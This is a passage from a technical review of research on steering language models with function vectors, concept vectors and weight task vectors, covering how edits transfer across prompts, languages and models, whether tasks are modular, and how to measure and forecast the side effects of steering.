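$$\text{score} = \rho\big(\cos(a_p, a_q),\ s_{pq}\big)$$

Here a is the head's output at the last token, and s is 1 if the two prompts express the same concept and 0 otherwise.

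Concept vectors did less than function vectors to push the model toward the right answer when the formats matched, but their effects changed less when the formats differed. They also seem to represent the concept independently of the prompt's language. When the test prompts were in Spanish, concept vectors from English prompts made the model give Spanish antonyms.

However, concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples. They can strengthen a task that the prompt already suggests, but an editor still needs a function vector to start a task from scratch. The comparison may also overstate how well both kinds of vector work on antonyms, because the researchers used antonym prompts to choose the strength and the number of heads. They ended up multiplying the vectors by 10 or 15 and building them from one to five heads.

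### Why rewording does less harm than a new format

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Nadaf | *Causality ≠ Invariance* |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the prompt | Wording only | Answer format or language |
| What the test prompt specifies | Names the task | Gives examples of two competing tasks |
| Vector | Difference between prompts with and without examples | Sum of whole head outputs |
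| Strength | Best one for each test | One per model |

All of Nadaf's templates are open-ended and in English, so they never require the kind of change that caused trouble in the other experiment. The way Nadaf builds the vectors should also help, because subtracting two averages that use the same template should remove much of what the template contributes. A vector built by summing whole head outputs keeps that contribution.

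Nadaf's test prompts also state the task, as in "What is the antonym of hot?", so the vector may only have to make the model answer directly. Adding a vector for a different task would test this. When Shih and colleagues did this in Qwen, the wrong vector worked at least as well as the right one. Nadaf's results are therefore better evidence that a vector still works when the prompt is reworded than that it determines which task the model does.

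Near-orthogonal directions don't by themselves show that a vector will fail in a new format. Nadaf compared the similarity of vectors with how well they transferred between templates. The task alone explained 40 to 59% of the variation in accuracy, and similarity added at most 1.1 percentage points. The multiple-choice vector made the model produce a bracket, which is stronger evidence of a format problem.

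Another experiment in *Causality ≠ Invariance* suggests that the formats share some mechanisms. The researchers took a head's average output from prompts in one format and patched it into a prompt in another format that had mismatched examples. Outputs from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right answer to an open-ended English question by up to 0.23, so they carry some useful information about the concept. In the opposite direction, the gain was at most 0.02. Largely the same heads mattered in most directions, but their outputs depended on the format.

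So an editor can expect a vector to keep working after moderate rewording of an open-ended question, but not after a change in how the model has to answer. Nobody has yet combined the two designs by testing whether Nadaf's difference vectors transfer between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, with settings fixed in advance and prompts that don't name the task.

### Changing the language

Translation tests whether a vector specifies a particular language or only the general operation of translating. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Tiny Aya, using examples that translate English into French, German or Spanish. They added each vector while the model processed an English word with no examples, and checked translations of 120 words into ten languages.

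A vector from any one of the three languages moved the correct translation up the model's ranking of next tokens in all ten. For "password", it raised Gemma's probability of writing the Italian "parola" by 11 percentage points and the Spanish "contraseña" by 3. Of the ten highest-scoring heads for each language, eight were the same across languages in Gemma, seven in Llama and six in Tiny Aya.

As Laiyk and colleagues point out, the correct word can rise from rank 10,000 to rank 5,000 and still be far from the model's choice. A vector that favours translations in several languages at once may also be less useful to someone who wants French in particular. The signal seems closer to "answer in another language" than to "answer in French".

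The salty-and-sweet experiments support the same conclusion. Function vectors from Spanish prompts made French answers more likely, by almost as much as vectors from French prompts did. The test prompts contained French translations, from which the model could have inferred which foreign language to use.

Tasks other than translation may benefit from this sharing. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses vectors to recognize emotions across languages, and reports that they complement prompts that contain examples in several languages.

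### Instructions instead of examples

Most people tell a model what to do in words instead of giving it ten examples. If both kinds of prompt produced the same internal representation of the task, a vector extracted from either would work equally well. To test whether they do, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from written instructions such as "Map country names to their capitals".

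Instructions have no labels to shuffle, so the researchers scored the heads using other uninformative prompts: random tokens about as probable as the instruction, passages from Wikipedia, and instructions for different tasks. Otherwise they followed Todd and colleagues' procedure on about 50 tasks. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy on prompts without examples from below 20% to above 50%.

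The top attention heads for instructions were mostly different from the top heads for examples. The two top-20 lists shared seven heads in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. Two random sets of that size would share fewer than one on average, so the mechanisms partly overlap. In the four main models, the top heads for examples had two to five times the average causal effect of those for instructions, which suggests that the model spreads its response to an instruction over more components.

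The researchers then built some vectors from the heads found with instructions and the activations recorded with examples, and others from the heads found with examples and the activations recorded with instructions. Both kinds did worse than the unmixed vectors, but the first kind usually did better than the second. Heads that matter for instructions therefore seem to play a minor part in learning from examples too.

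Adding both vectors improved accuracy in three of the four main models. Some of this gain came from a stronger intervention, because adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well. Each kind of vector also did worse in the other's test setting, and the drop was larger for instruction vectors. Davidson and colleagues note that their results can't rule out a shared representation that this method doesn't detect.

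### Other models

An editor normally extracts a new vector for each model, since the same activations can represent different things in different models. But a vector from one version of a model can sometimes work in another version. Davidson and colleagues took instruction vectors from models trained further to follow instructions and added them to the original base models. Accuracy rose substantially in three base models, nearly to the level of the trained versions, but barely changed or fell slightly in the Llama 3.2 models.

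The extraction procedure itself works much better on some models than on others. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 11 tasks: antonyms, past tenses, capitals, and translation between English and four other languages. The table shows the percentage of model-task combinations in which a vector reached a given share of the same model's accuracy with five examples.

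| Method | Half | Three quarters | Nine tenths | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, searched settings | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| In-context task vector | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

These figures are best-case results. Every row uses the best layer, and the second row also uses the best of eight strengths and eight numbers of heads, which makes 2,048 settings for a model with 32 layers. Even after this search, about a quarter of the combinations didn't reach half the accuracy the model had with examples.

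Translation out of English was especially weak. It needed 64 or 128 heads, while translation into English and the non-translation tasks worked best with fewer. The shared signal that Laiyk and colleagues found could partly explain this, since a small set of heads may trigger translation without specifying the target language.

Some models needed many heads even for simpler tasks. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. Ten heads were enough in GPT-J, but that result doesn't hold for every model, and neither does the idea that models keep tasks in a few places.

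Da Silva and colleagues found no property, such as layer count or vocabulary size, that clearly predicted which models respond well. Further training to follow instructions tended to help function vectors and harm in-context task vectors. In Nadaf's experiments, instruction-tuned models also responded better to the difference vectors, by 21 points on average for Llama, 9 for Gemma and 7 for Mistral. In-context task vectors were more dependable in larger models, and worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters.

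### Looking inside the model instead of testing it

An editor would save work if they could judge a vector by inspecting the model's activations. The logit lens, a common tool for inspecting them, applies the model's output layer to the residual stream at an earlier layer to show which words already score highest there.

Nadaf expected to find cases where the lens could read the right answer but the vector failed to produce it. Only three of the 72 combinations of task and model fit this pattern. In ten others, the vector worked although the lens rarely found the answer among its top ten words at any layer. The clearest case was capitals in base Llama, where a vector reached 88% accuracy while the lens never found more than 5.6% of the answers. Nadaf concludes that the vectors act as instructions for a computation and don't point towards particular answers.

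The comparison is less surprising than it sounds, because those readings come from runs without the vector. Without it, base Llama named the right capital only 8% of the time, so the lens had little to detect. The readings from runs with the vector are more informative, and in base Llama they stayed below 8% for capitals. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, since Nadaf counted the steered model as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in its next five tokens, but counted the lens as correct only if the answer was the very next token.

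The result also depends on the model and the tool used to read the answers. In instruction-tuned Mistral, a vector raised the share of object colours readable with the lens from 1% to 92%. A small neural network trained to read the answers succeeded in five of the ten cases where the lens had failed. A poor reading is therefore weak evidence that a vector won't work, and a monitor that looks only for answer words could miss a vector that works.

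### When a vector performs the wrong task

A vector can also pass behavioural tests while making the model perform a different task from the intended one, as an experiment from August 2026 shows. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 3B examples that move a month forward by a fixed number of places, such as "March" to "June" for a shift of three. They extracted a function vector for each shift from 0 to 11 and repeated this with examples drawn from six different sets of months.

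The vectors passed three standard checks. The model could do each task from the examples. Vectors from separate halves of the prompts were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. Even for the worst set, adding the vectors to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 8% to 26%.

But many of the vectors made the model name a month next to the one in the question, whatever the size of the shift. The researchers measured this with a margin, which is the share of correct answers minus the share of answers that name an adjacent month. They averaged it over shifts from 2 to 10, where an adjacent month is never correct.

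| Months in the examples | Distinct months per prompt | Accuracy with examples, hardest shift | Margin with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 38% | +0.35 |
| Nine | 7.1 | 44% | +0.34 |
| January to June | 4.9 | 83% | −0.31 |
| July to December | 4.9 | 81% | −0.46 |
| January to April | 3.0 | 61% | −0.70 |
| September to December | 3.0 | 54% | −0.94 |

The rise in accuracy was misleading because the figure was an average over all 12 shifts. Without a vector, the model repeats the month it is given, which is correct only for a shift of 0, or one time in 12. Vectors that worked only for shifts of 0, 1 and 11 would score 3 out of 12, or 25%, which is about what the researchers observed.

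Every prompt had the same number of examples, so prompts that drew on fewer months repeated some of them. The narrow sets even scored higher on the first check, because those prompts were easier for the model. The model also answered correctly for months that weren't in the examples, so it had learned the intended task, but the vector had captured something else. None of 672 combinations of layer and strength gave the faulty vectors a positive margin.

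This result covers one model and one family of tasks, and in-context task vectors failed here even with all 12 months. The four sets that failed were also runs of consecutive months, so they could have failed because the inputs were too close together, too few, or both. Examples using only January, April, July and October would help distinguish these causes.

Even so, the case suggests several tests that cost little:

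- **Count the distinct inputs.** Ten examples that repeat three words say less about the task than ten different ones.
- **Name the likeliest wrong task and test where its answers differ.** If every country in the examples has its largest city as its capital, the vector might stand for "largest city". A question about Australia would show whether the model answers "Canberra" or "Sydney".
- **Report each variant separately.** An average can be high because a few variants happen to share their answers with the wrong task.
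- **Compare with real vectors whose task labels have been shuffled.** In the month experiment, pass marks based on random numbers were about 150 times too low on two measures and 100 times too high on another.
- **Fix the layer and strength first.** An editor can choose them on one set of prompts, then test on another with a different format and no mention of the task.

### Tasks the model can't already do

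A vector seems to bring out abilities that a model already has, without adding new ones. In Nadaf's six models, accuracy with a vector had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.87 with accuracy without one. Accuracy with examples may predict accuracy with a vector even better. For base Llama, the average scores on the 12 tasks give a correlation of 0.92 between accuracy with a vector and accuracy with five examples, compared with 0.87 for prompts without examples.

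Task vectors did poorly on tasks that the model also failed when given examples. Base Llama correctly named the category a thing belongs to 9% of the time with examples and 8.5% with a vector, while base Gemma managed 92% and 90%. The difficulty came from Llama's abilities rather than the type of task. Base Llama failed to spell words backwards for a similar reason, scoring 7% with examples and 3% with a vector.

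Poor results from one kind of prompt don't prove that a model lacks an ability, though. Instruction-tuned Gemma correctly gave the first letter of a word 15% of the time with examples, 41% without them and 75% with a vector. The model evidently could do the task, but the examples seem to have lowered its accuracy. Base Llama's accuracy on capitals rose from 8% without examples to 67% with a vector, and reached 84% with examples alone. An editor should therefore try several prompts before concluding that a model lacks the ability a vector is meant to trigger.

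A task vector can also fail on a task the model is able to do. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* tested two tasks on sentences such as "I do not call customer service often". In one, the model had to find the negating word, and in the other, it had to find the part of the sentence that the word negates and either copy it out, put brackets around it or give its last word. The test counted only sentences the model had handled correctly when given ten examples.

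When the task was to find the negating word, vectors recovered about 90% of GPT-J's answers and 80% of Qwen3-4B's. When it was to find the negated part, they recovered between 0 and 50%, depending on the model, the kind of vector and the form of the answer. In-context task vectors did better than function vectors. Given examples, Qwen3-4B put the brackets in the right place 70% of the time, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the poor results. The answers were longer than one word, which may make the task harder to compress into one vector.

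Finding the negating word is also weak evidence that a vector captures negation, because a vector that only makes the model look for "not" or "no" could do the same. With ten examples, the two models found the word 62% and 64% of the time, slightly less often than a simple baseline (65%).

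## Checking what else a task edit changes

An edit that makes a model translate a word may also change how it handles requests unrelated to translation. Neighbourhood prompts can't detect this, so the editor has to test the model's other abilities and habits.

People who expect a model's other behaviours to survive a task edit often say that tasks are modular. This can mean that a model uses separate parts for separate tasks, or that an editor can change one behaviour without changing others, but neither claim implies the other. A pocket calculator adds and subtracts with much the same circuitry, yet pressing a key switches cleanly between the two. Two tasks could also use entirely different neurons and still interfere, because every layer writes to the same residual stream.

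### Switching the task while the prompt stays the same

Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, switched Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B between two tasks that use the same parts. Each prompt lists three numbered facts about connections between made-up names, such as "Perepoda -> Botageto is present". One task asks whether the connection in Fact 1 is present, and the other asks about Fact 2. The facts are in the prompt, so the experiment tests which information the model uses, not what it has stored.

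They built the edit in three steps:

1. They collected pairs of prompts that differ only in the digit "1" or "2" in the question. In every pair, Facts 1 and 2 were both present or both absent, so the two questions had the same answer and the difference between them couldn't give it away.
2. They averaged the difference in the residual stream before layer 12, at every token from that digit to the end of the prompt.
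3. They added this average to new prompts that asked about Fact 1, and subtracted it from prompts that asked about Fact 2, without enlarging it.

Before the edit, both models answered all 1,024 test prompts correctly. The edit switched every answer on the 512 prompts where the two questions have opposite answers, and changed none on the other 512. An edit that only reversed the output would have switched those too. Random changes of the same size altered no answers.

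The edited models were also about as confident in the new answer as they had been in the old one. Before the edit, Gemma scored the answer to the written question 8.99 logits above the alternative, and afterwards it scored it 8.97 logits below. In Qwen, the gap went from 24.10 to −24.13.

In a related experiment, Mohapatra and Bassett changed a fact inside the model and left the task alone. They added the difference in activations between "present" and "absent" at the tokens that state one connection. This moved the answer 13 to 17 logits further in Gemma, and 36 to 52 further in Qwen, when the question depended on that connection than when it didn't. So in these prompts, an editor can change either the fact or the task without changing the text.

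The function vectors that Shih and colleagues tested were far larger than the natural change at a single token. This edit adds a change of natural size at several tokens, starting at the digit that specifies the task, so attention in later layers draws on an altered instruction. A vector added only at the last token leaves the original instruction or examples in place, and it may need to be large to outweigh them. This explanation is untested, because the two experiments differ in models, tasks and layers. The smaller edit is less convenient because it requires knowing where the instruction is in the prompt.

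A perfect score on these prompts is narrow evidence. The two tasks differ by one digit, a much smaller change than switching from antonyms to translation. The 512 unchanged answers come from the same two questions, so an editor can't use them to check whether the model can still write code or refuse a harmful request.

### The same heads respond to a different fact

Mohapatra and Bassett then chose two attention heads in each model that contribute to the answer, both well after the edited layer. They changed one fact in the prompt and measured how much each head's output changed at the last token. The table gives the average squared change for prompts that ask about Fact 1.

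| Head | Fact 1, unedited | Fact 1, edited | Fact 2, unedited | Fact 2, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, earlier | 81.6 | 8.4 | 6.5 | 83.5 |
| Gemma, later | 16.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 16.7 |
| Qwen, earlier | 23.4 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 22.7 |
| Qwen, later | 63.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 66.3 |

After the edit, the heads responded to Fact 2 about as strongly as they had to Fact 1. Most other heads in the late layers did the same. On a scale where 1 means a head has completely swapped its responses to the two facts, the median head in the last nine layers scored 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen.

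The models therefore don't have separate sets of late heads for Fact 1 and Fact 2. But the measurements don't show that each of these heads selects the fact. If earlier layers have already computed the answer, a head that only passes it on will respond to whichever fact determines that answer.

Neither of the two heads alone accounts for the switch. Restoring either one to its unedited output, with the edit still in place, undid only 0.6 to 1.6% of the shift in the answer.

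The effect of one head on another also changes with the task. In Falcon-H1 1.5B, the same small change to one head changed a later head more than twice as much when the question was about a direct connection as when it was about a two-step path through the same graph. In Gemma and Qwen, the researchers used test changes to an earlier head to predict how a later head would respond to a new fact. In Gemma, predictions based on the matching condition (edited or unedited) had 53.6% less error than predictions based on the average of both conditions, but in Qwen they had only 5.0% less. A causal test of a head under one task may therefore not reliably show what that head does under another, at least in some models.

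### Heads that oppose the right answer

Switching off attention heads is another way to change how a model does a task, but it can make the model worse at it. In Wang's experiments on small Pythia models, switching off the heads that suppress the right label, called cancellers, made the models better at labelling pairs of numbers, while switching off the heads that support it, called writers, made them worse.

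The two groups can hide each other's effects. In the smallest model, on one family of rules, switching off the eight writers multiplied the odds of the right label over the wrong one by about 0.78, averaged on a log scale. Switching off the six cancellers multiplied them by about 1.33. Switching off all fourteen left the odds unchanged, so someone who only tested them together might conclude that they did nothing.

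Deleting those six cancelling heads to improve the labelling task would also make the model worse at antonyms. Without them, the right antonym's score fell by 1.56 logits, enough to cut its odds against an answer with an unchanged score almost fivefold. On country capitals, the right answer's score rose slightly.

Ranking heads by the absolute size of their effect doesn't avoid the problem. On one family of rules, Wang's top 20 heads by this measure included 9 of the 14 cancellers and only 1 of the 27 writers, counted over the three models. On the other family, they included 16 of the 27 writers and 1 of the 13 cancellers.

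The evidence for the gains in accuracy is weaker than the evidence for the changes in odds. When Wang replaced the cancellers' outputs with their averages instead of zeros, accuracy no longer rose in every case, and the changes ranged from −0.2 to +7.4 points. Doing the same to the writers raised accuracy in all three models on one family of rules, even though it made the right label less likely on average. Since the unedited models were barely better than chance, a rise in accuracy is weak evidence that the deleted heads were harmful.

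### Separate neurons for broad domains

Larger models show clearer separation between broad groups of tasks. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each domain relies on a different network of brain regions in humans, and the researchers asked whether language models develop a similar division.

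For each task, they looked for the most important neurons in the feed-forward layers. They used pairs of similar prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =", and scored each neuron as

$$\text{score} = (z - z')\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}$$

Here z and z′ are the neuron's activations on the two prompts, and L measures how strongly the model favors the right answer. A neuron scores highly if its activation differs between the prompts and the answer depends on that activation. The score approximates the result of activation patching without a separate run for every neuron.

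The researchers kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Then, while the model did one task, they disrupted another task's top neurons by giving them the activations they would have on the alternative prompt. The table shows how much accuracy fell.

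| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Number of tasks | Other tasks in the domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Averaged over all pairs of tasks, the drop was 25.9% within a domain and 2.5% across domains. Formal reasoning has the most influence on the 25.9% because its 20 tasks make up 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. Weighting each domain equally would give about 19%, still far above the 2.5% across domains.

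Tasks in one domain share vocabulary, which could make their neurons overlap even if the model reasoned about each task differently. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, which represents the meanings of words but can't do these reasoning tasks. GPT-2 separated language from the rest, but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another, so shared vocabulary is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

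Disrupting the neurons for one formal task badly damaged other formal tasks, so the neurons are separated by domain rather than by individual task. This makes the results less encouraging for an editor who wants to change a single task. Antonyms, plurals and past tenses would probably all fall within the language domain. Even across domains, the neurons overlap by 3.0%, about 60 times the overlap expected between two random sets.

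The study also covers only feed-forward neurons, while function vectors come from attention heads, and in GPT-J the same ten heads served every task.

### Separation that single neurons don't show

A network can also keep two computations apart without giving either of them its own neurons. Suppose two neurons have the activations

$$x = a + b, \qquad y = a - b$$

and one task needs the quantity a while another needs b. Silencing either neuron damages both tasks. But a equals (x + y)/2, so an editor can calculate a and subtract it from both activations. This leaves x = b and y = −b, which removes what the first task needs and preserves everything the second one needs.

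Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for separations of this kind. They multiply a network's activations h by a matrix Q, which they train to sort the result into three blocks:

$$Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{rest}}\,]$$

The first two blocks should each contain what one function needs, and the third contains everything else. The researchers compared matrices that only reorder neurons, matrices that rotate activations, and more general invertible matrices. If reordering is enough to separate the two functions, they already use separate neurons.

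They tested the blocks by erasing them in small recurrent networks trained on several tasks. If the blocks separate two tasks well, erasing one damages task A and spares task B, while erasing the other does the reverse. In one type of network, an index of this two-way selectivity was 0.00 when they assigned whole neurons to tasks. It rose to 0.37 with a rotation and 0.47 with a general matrix, so looking only at single neurons would have missed the separation.

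In language models, researchers tried to separate grammar and meaning into two blocks, then used each block to find similar sentences. When the matrix only reordered neurons, the meaning block found sentences with matching grammar 67% as often as the grammar block did. This fell to 15% with a rotation and 6% with a general matrix, so the grammar block was then much better than the meaning block at matching grammar.

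This is evidence that the two kinds of information are separable in the activations. Saha and colleagues didn't erase a block in a language model and check what the model could still write, so it isn't yet evidence that the two can be controlled separately. Grammar and meaning are also much broader than a task such as forming plurals.

How a network is trained may affect how separate its tasks become. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) added a training penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*. The later layers then specialized by task, while the earliest ones stayed shared. These networks were far smaller than a language model.

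### Side effects of steering a trait

Changing how a model performs one task may affect another even when the neurons for each are in different layers. Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026), in *Selective Neuron Amplification*, found neurons in GPT-2 Medium that respond to arithmetic in layer 8 and others that respond to poetry in layer 21. Amplifying 15 of the arithmetic neurons by a factor of 2.5 lowered the fluency of the model's poetry by 8 to 12 percentage points, but amplifying the poetry neurons had no meaningful effect on arithmetic. This is probably because layer 21 processes the output of layer 8, which runs first. The result comes from one setting in a small model from 2019, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

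In a much larger experiment, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) systematically measured the side effects of steering 67 behaviours in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B, which they report in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. The behaviours are traits of an answer, such as concision, initiative or empathy, rather than input-output tasks like translation, and the steering vectors aren't function vectors. For each trait, the researchers took the average activation on prompts that express it, subtracted the average on prompts that suppress it, and added the result at every token.

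In each model, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed their intended trait. The researchers tried each of these at five strengths on 96 prompts, which ranged from vague requests to borderline harmful ones. Another model scored every answer on all 67 traits, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers measured the side effect on each trait as the slope of its score against steering strength.

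Steering one trait significantly changed another in 33% of the tested pairs in Gemma 3 4B, 49% in Gemma 3 12B and 50% in Qwen2.5 7B. Depending on the model, steering a trait changed an average of 22 to 33 others, but the number varied widely between traits. In Gemma 3 4B, steering initiative changed 36 other traits, while steering detection of harmful intent changed 9.

The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, measured between the strongest pushes against and towards a trait that left the text readable. Steering in one direction from the unedited model would therefore have about half this effect. Some effects were much larger. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative by 1.09 points. In a small control test, random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points.

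Many of these links are unsurprising. A model steered towards minimal answers gives fewer examples, since a short answer has little room for them. A single pattern, in which answers become more elaborate or terser, accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. But roughly half of the significant effects hardly changed when Ong and colleagues removed this pattern from the data.

Traits like these can show up in almost any answer, so they may interfere with one another more than narrow tasks do. The rate of 33 to 50% therefore can't be used as an estimate for function vectors. Nadaf's low rate of harm can't either, because it is based only on accuracy on the steered task. An editor could test for effects on other behaviour by keeping a translation vector active while the model responds to arithmetic questions and harmful requests, then comparing the results with those for a random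 vector of the same length.

### Predicting side effects before steering

A common shortcut is to compare the direction of a new steering vector with those of the vectors for other behaviours, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. For example, a low similarity to the vector for refusing harmful requests might suggest that the new vector does not affect refusal.

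Ong and colleagues found this check unreliable, partly because steering one trait often affects a second trait differently from how steering the second affects the first. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of traits that significantly affected each other, 18 to 26% had opposite effects like these. Layer order may explain such differences in GPT-2, but it can't explain them here because the researchers steered every trait in a given model at the same layer.

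Cosine similarity can't capture this, because

$$\cos(v_i, v_j) = \cos(v_j, v_i)$$

Cosine similarity gives the same prediction for the effect of trait i on trait j as for the effect of j on i. If the two effects have opposite signs, at least one prediction is wrong. On traits held out from the fitting, it explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variation in side effects in the three models. The best of several refined versions reached 23%. Similarity to the refusal vector didn't predict the effect on refusal either, so a low similarity isn't evidence that a vector is safe.

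The forecast that Ong and colleagues propose treats the steered trait and the affected trait differently:

$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i)^\top r_j$$

The vector vᵢ steers trait i. The matrix W estimates how a change at the steered layer will look four or five layers later. The vector rⱼ is a probe that estimates the score for trait j from those later activations. Swapping i and j now gives a different prediction, because a trait's steering vector and its probe are different vectors. The researchers fitted W and the probes on about 1,300 to 2,000 unsteered answers per model. Measuring the side effects directly took about 128,000 steered answers per model.

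The table shows the average rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects for steering vectors held out from the fitting. It includes only traits that the probes could recognize well. The third method needs side effects already measured for other vectors.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Forecast from unsteered answers | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
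| Copying the effects of the most similar vector | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecast predicts the direction of a side effect better than its size. Among the tenth of side effects it ranked as largest, it correctly predicted whether the trait would increase or decrease 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Knowing which traits are easily moved by steering of any kind identified the largest effects better than the forecast did. Replacing the estimated change in activations with the real one improved the predictions only modestly, so most of the forecast's errors came from the probes.

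In principle, an editor could apply the same forecast to a function vector, because the forecast requires only the vector and probes for the traits of interest. Ong and colleagues didn't test this, and a function vector added at one token may spread through the model differently from a vector added at every token.

The measurements also depend on the model that scored the answers. A second model from another family ranked a subset of answers in nearly the same order (correlation 0.93). But when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 traits without seeing the first model's scores, the two sets of ratings met the study's standard of agreement, a rank correlation of at least 0.70, on only four traits.

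## Task edits in the weights and fact edits in the activations

ROME edits facts in the weights, while function vectors change the task through the activations, so a difference between their results could come from either what is edited or where the edit is made. Edits that change tasks in the weights and facts in the activations help separate these two effects.

### Adding and subtracting weight task vectors

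In the notation of Ilharco and colleagues, a weight task vector (the weights after fine-tuning minus those before) and the edit that applies it are

$$\tau_t = \theta_{\text{ft}}^{\,t} - \theta_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\,\tau_t$$

Here θ contains every weight in the model, and λ sets the strength of the edit. Suppose fine-tuning raises one weight from 0.50 to 0.56, so the vector's entry for it is 0.06. Applying the vector to the original model with λ = 1 reproduces the fine-tuned weight, and λ = 0.5 gives 0.53. A negative λ moves the weight away from its fine-tuned value, so λ = −1 gives 0.44.

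The 2022 edit that made GPT-2 Large less toxic used a negative λ. To get the vector, the researchers fine-tuned the model on toxic comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic. When they subtracted the vector from the original model, 0.8% of its outputs were toxic, compared with 1.8% when they fine-tuned it on non-toxic comments instead.

Subtraction also worked on CLIP, a family of image models. For eight tasks, such as recognizing traffic signs, it lowered the largest model's average accuracy from 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general image test, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. Random vectors of the same size lowered ImageNet accuracy just as much, so this loss may come from moving the weights that far in any direction.

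Weight task vectors also allow analogies like the one Todd and colleagues used to combine function vectors. To judge the sentiment of Yelp reviews without any labelled Yelp data, one can start from a vector for judging Amazon reviews and add the difference between Yelp and Amazon text:

$$\tau_{\text{Yelp, sentiment}} = \tau_{\text{Amazon, sentiment}} + (\tau_{\text{Yelp, text}} - \tau_{\text{Amazon, text}})$$

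The two "text" vectors come from training the model to predict unlabelled reviews. In the language model T5-small, this raised accuracy on Yelp from 88.6% to 89.9%, compared with 91.1% after training on labelled Yelp reviews. In T5-large, accuracy rose by only 0.1 points, but there was little room for improvement.

### Interference between added vectors

Adding two weight task vectors should give one model that can do both tasks. For pairs of the eight image tasks, the combined model kept 98.9% of the accuracy of separately fine-tuned models. A model combining all eight vectors kept 91.2%. One reason for the loss is that two tasks may need opposite changes to the same weight. If one vector raises a weight by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.2, the sum is 0.1, which may suit neither task.

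Later methods try to reduce this interference, as Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) describe in *First-Order Steering*. TIES removes small changes and resolves disagreements about sign before adding the vectors. DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. KnOTS first expresses the vectors in a shared set of directions. Kunda and colleagues propose a method, HeRD-Merging, that learns a correction for each combination of behaviours. For two behaviours, the change to a weight matrix is

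$$\Delta W = s_1\,\Delta W_1 + s_2\,\Delta W_2 + \eta\,s_1 s_2\,R$$

where s₁ and s₂ are the strengths of the two edits, R is the learned correction and η sets its size. The correction disappears when either strength is zero, so it doesn't affect a single edit. HeRD-Merging performs about as well as the older methods when it combines weight edits. Its advantage is that the combined edit is easier to convert into steering vectors.

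### Moving an edit between weights and activations

To convert a weight edit, Kunda and colleagues measure how the residual stream at one layer responds when they turn the edit up slightly from zero. For small strengths,

$$h'(x, s) \approx h(x) + \sum_k s_k\,\frac{\partial h'}{\partial s_k}(x, 0)$$

where h is the residual stream on prompt x before the edit, and h′ is the same stream afterwards. Averaging each derivative over many prompts gives one steering vector per behaviour. The approximation gets worse roughly with the square of the strength, and the averaging adds an error if the derivative varies between prompts. Kunda and colleagues report that these vectors control both single and combined behaviours more accurately than existing steering methods. Combining behaviours is a known difficulty for steering, so part of the advantage of weight task vectors may come from how training finds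 them.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) works out the limits of this equivalence. A feed-forward layer that receives x adds F(x) to it, so the residual stream becomes x + F(x). Changing the layer's output weights can rescale F(x) without changing x. Post-layer steering acts on the sum, so it usually can't change x and F(x) separately. Training both kinds of edit together improved accuracy by up to 3.8% over either alone, provided the researchers stopped them from learning the same change.

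A steering edit can also become a permanent part of the weights. If W writes to the residual stream and d is a direction of length 1 that represents a behaviour, the update

$$W' = W + a\,d\,d^\top W$$

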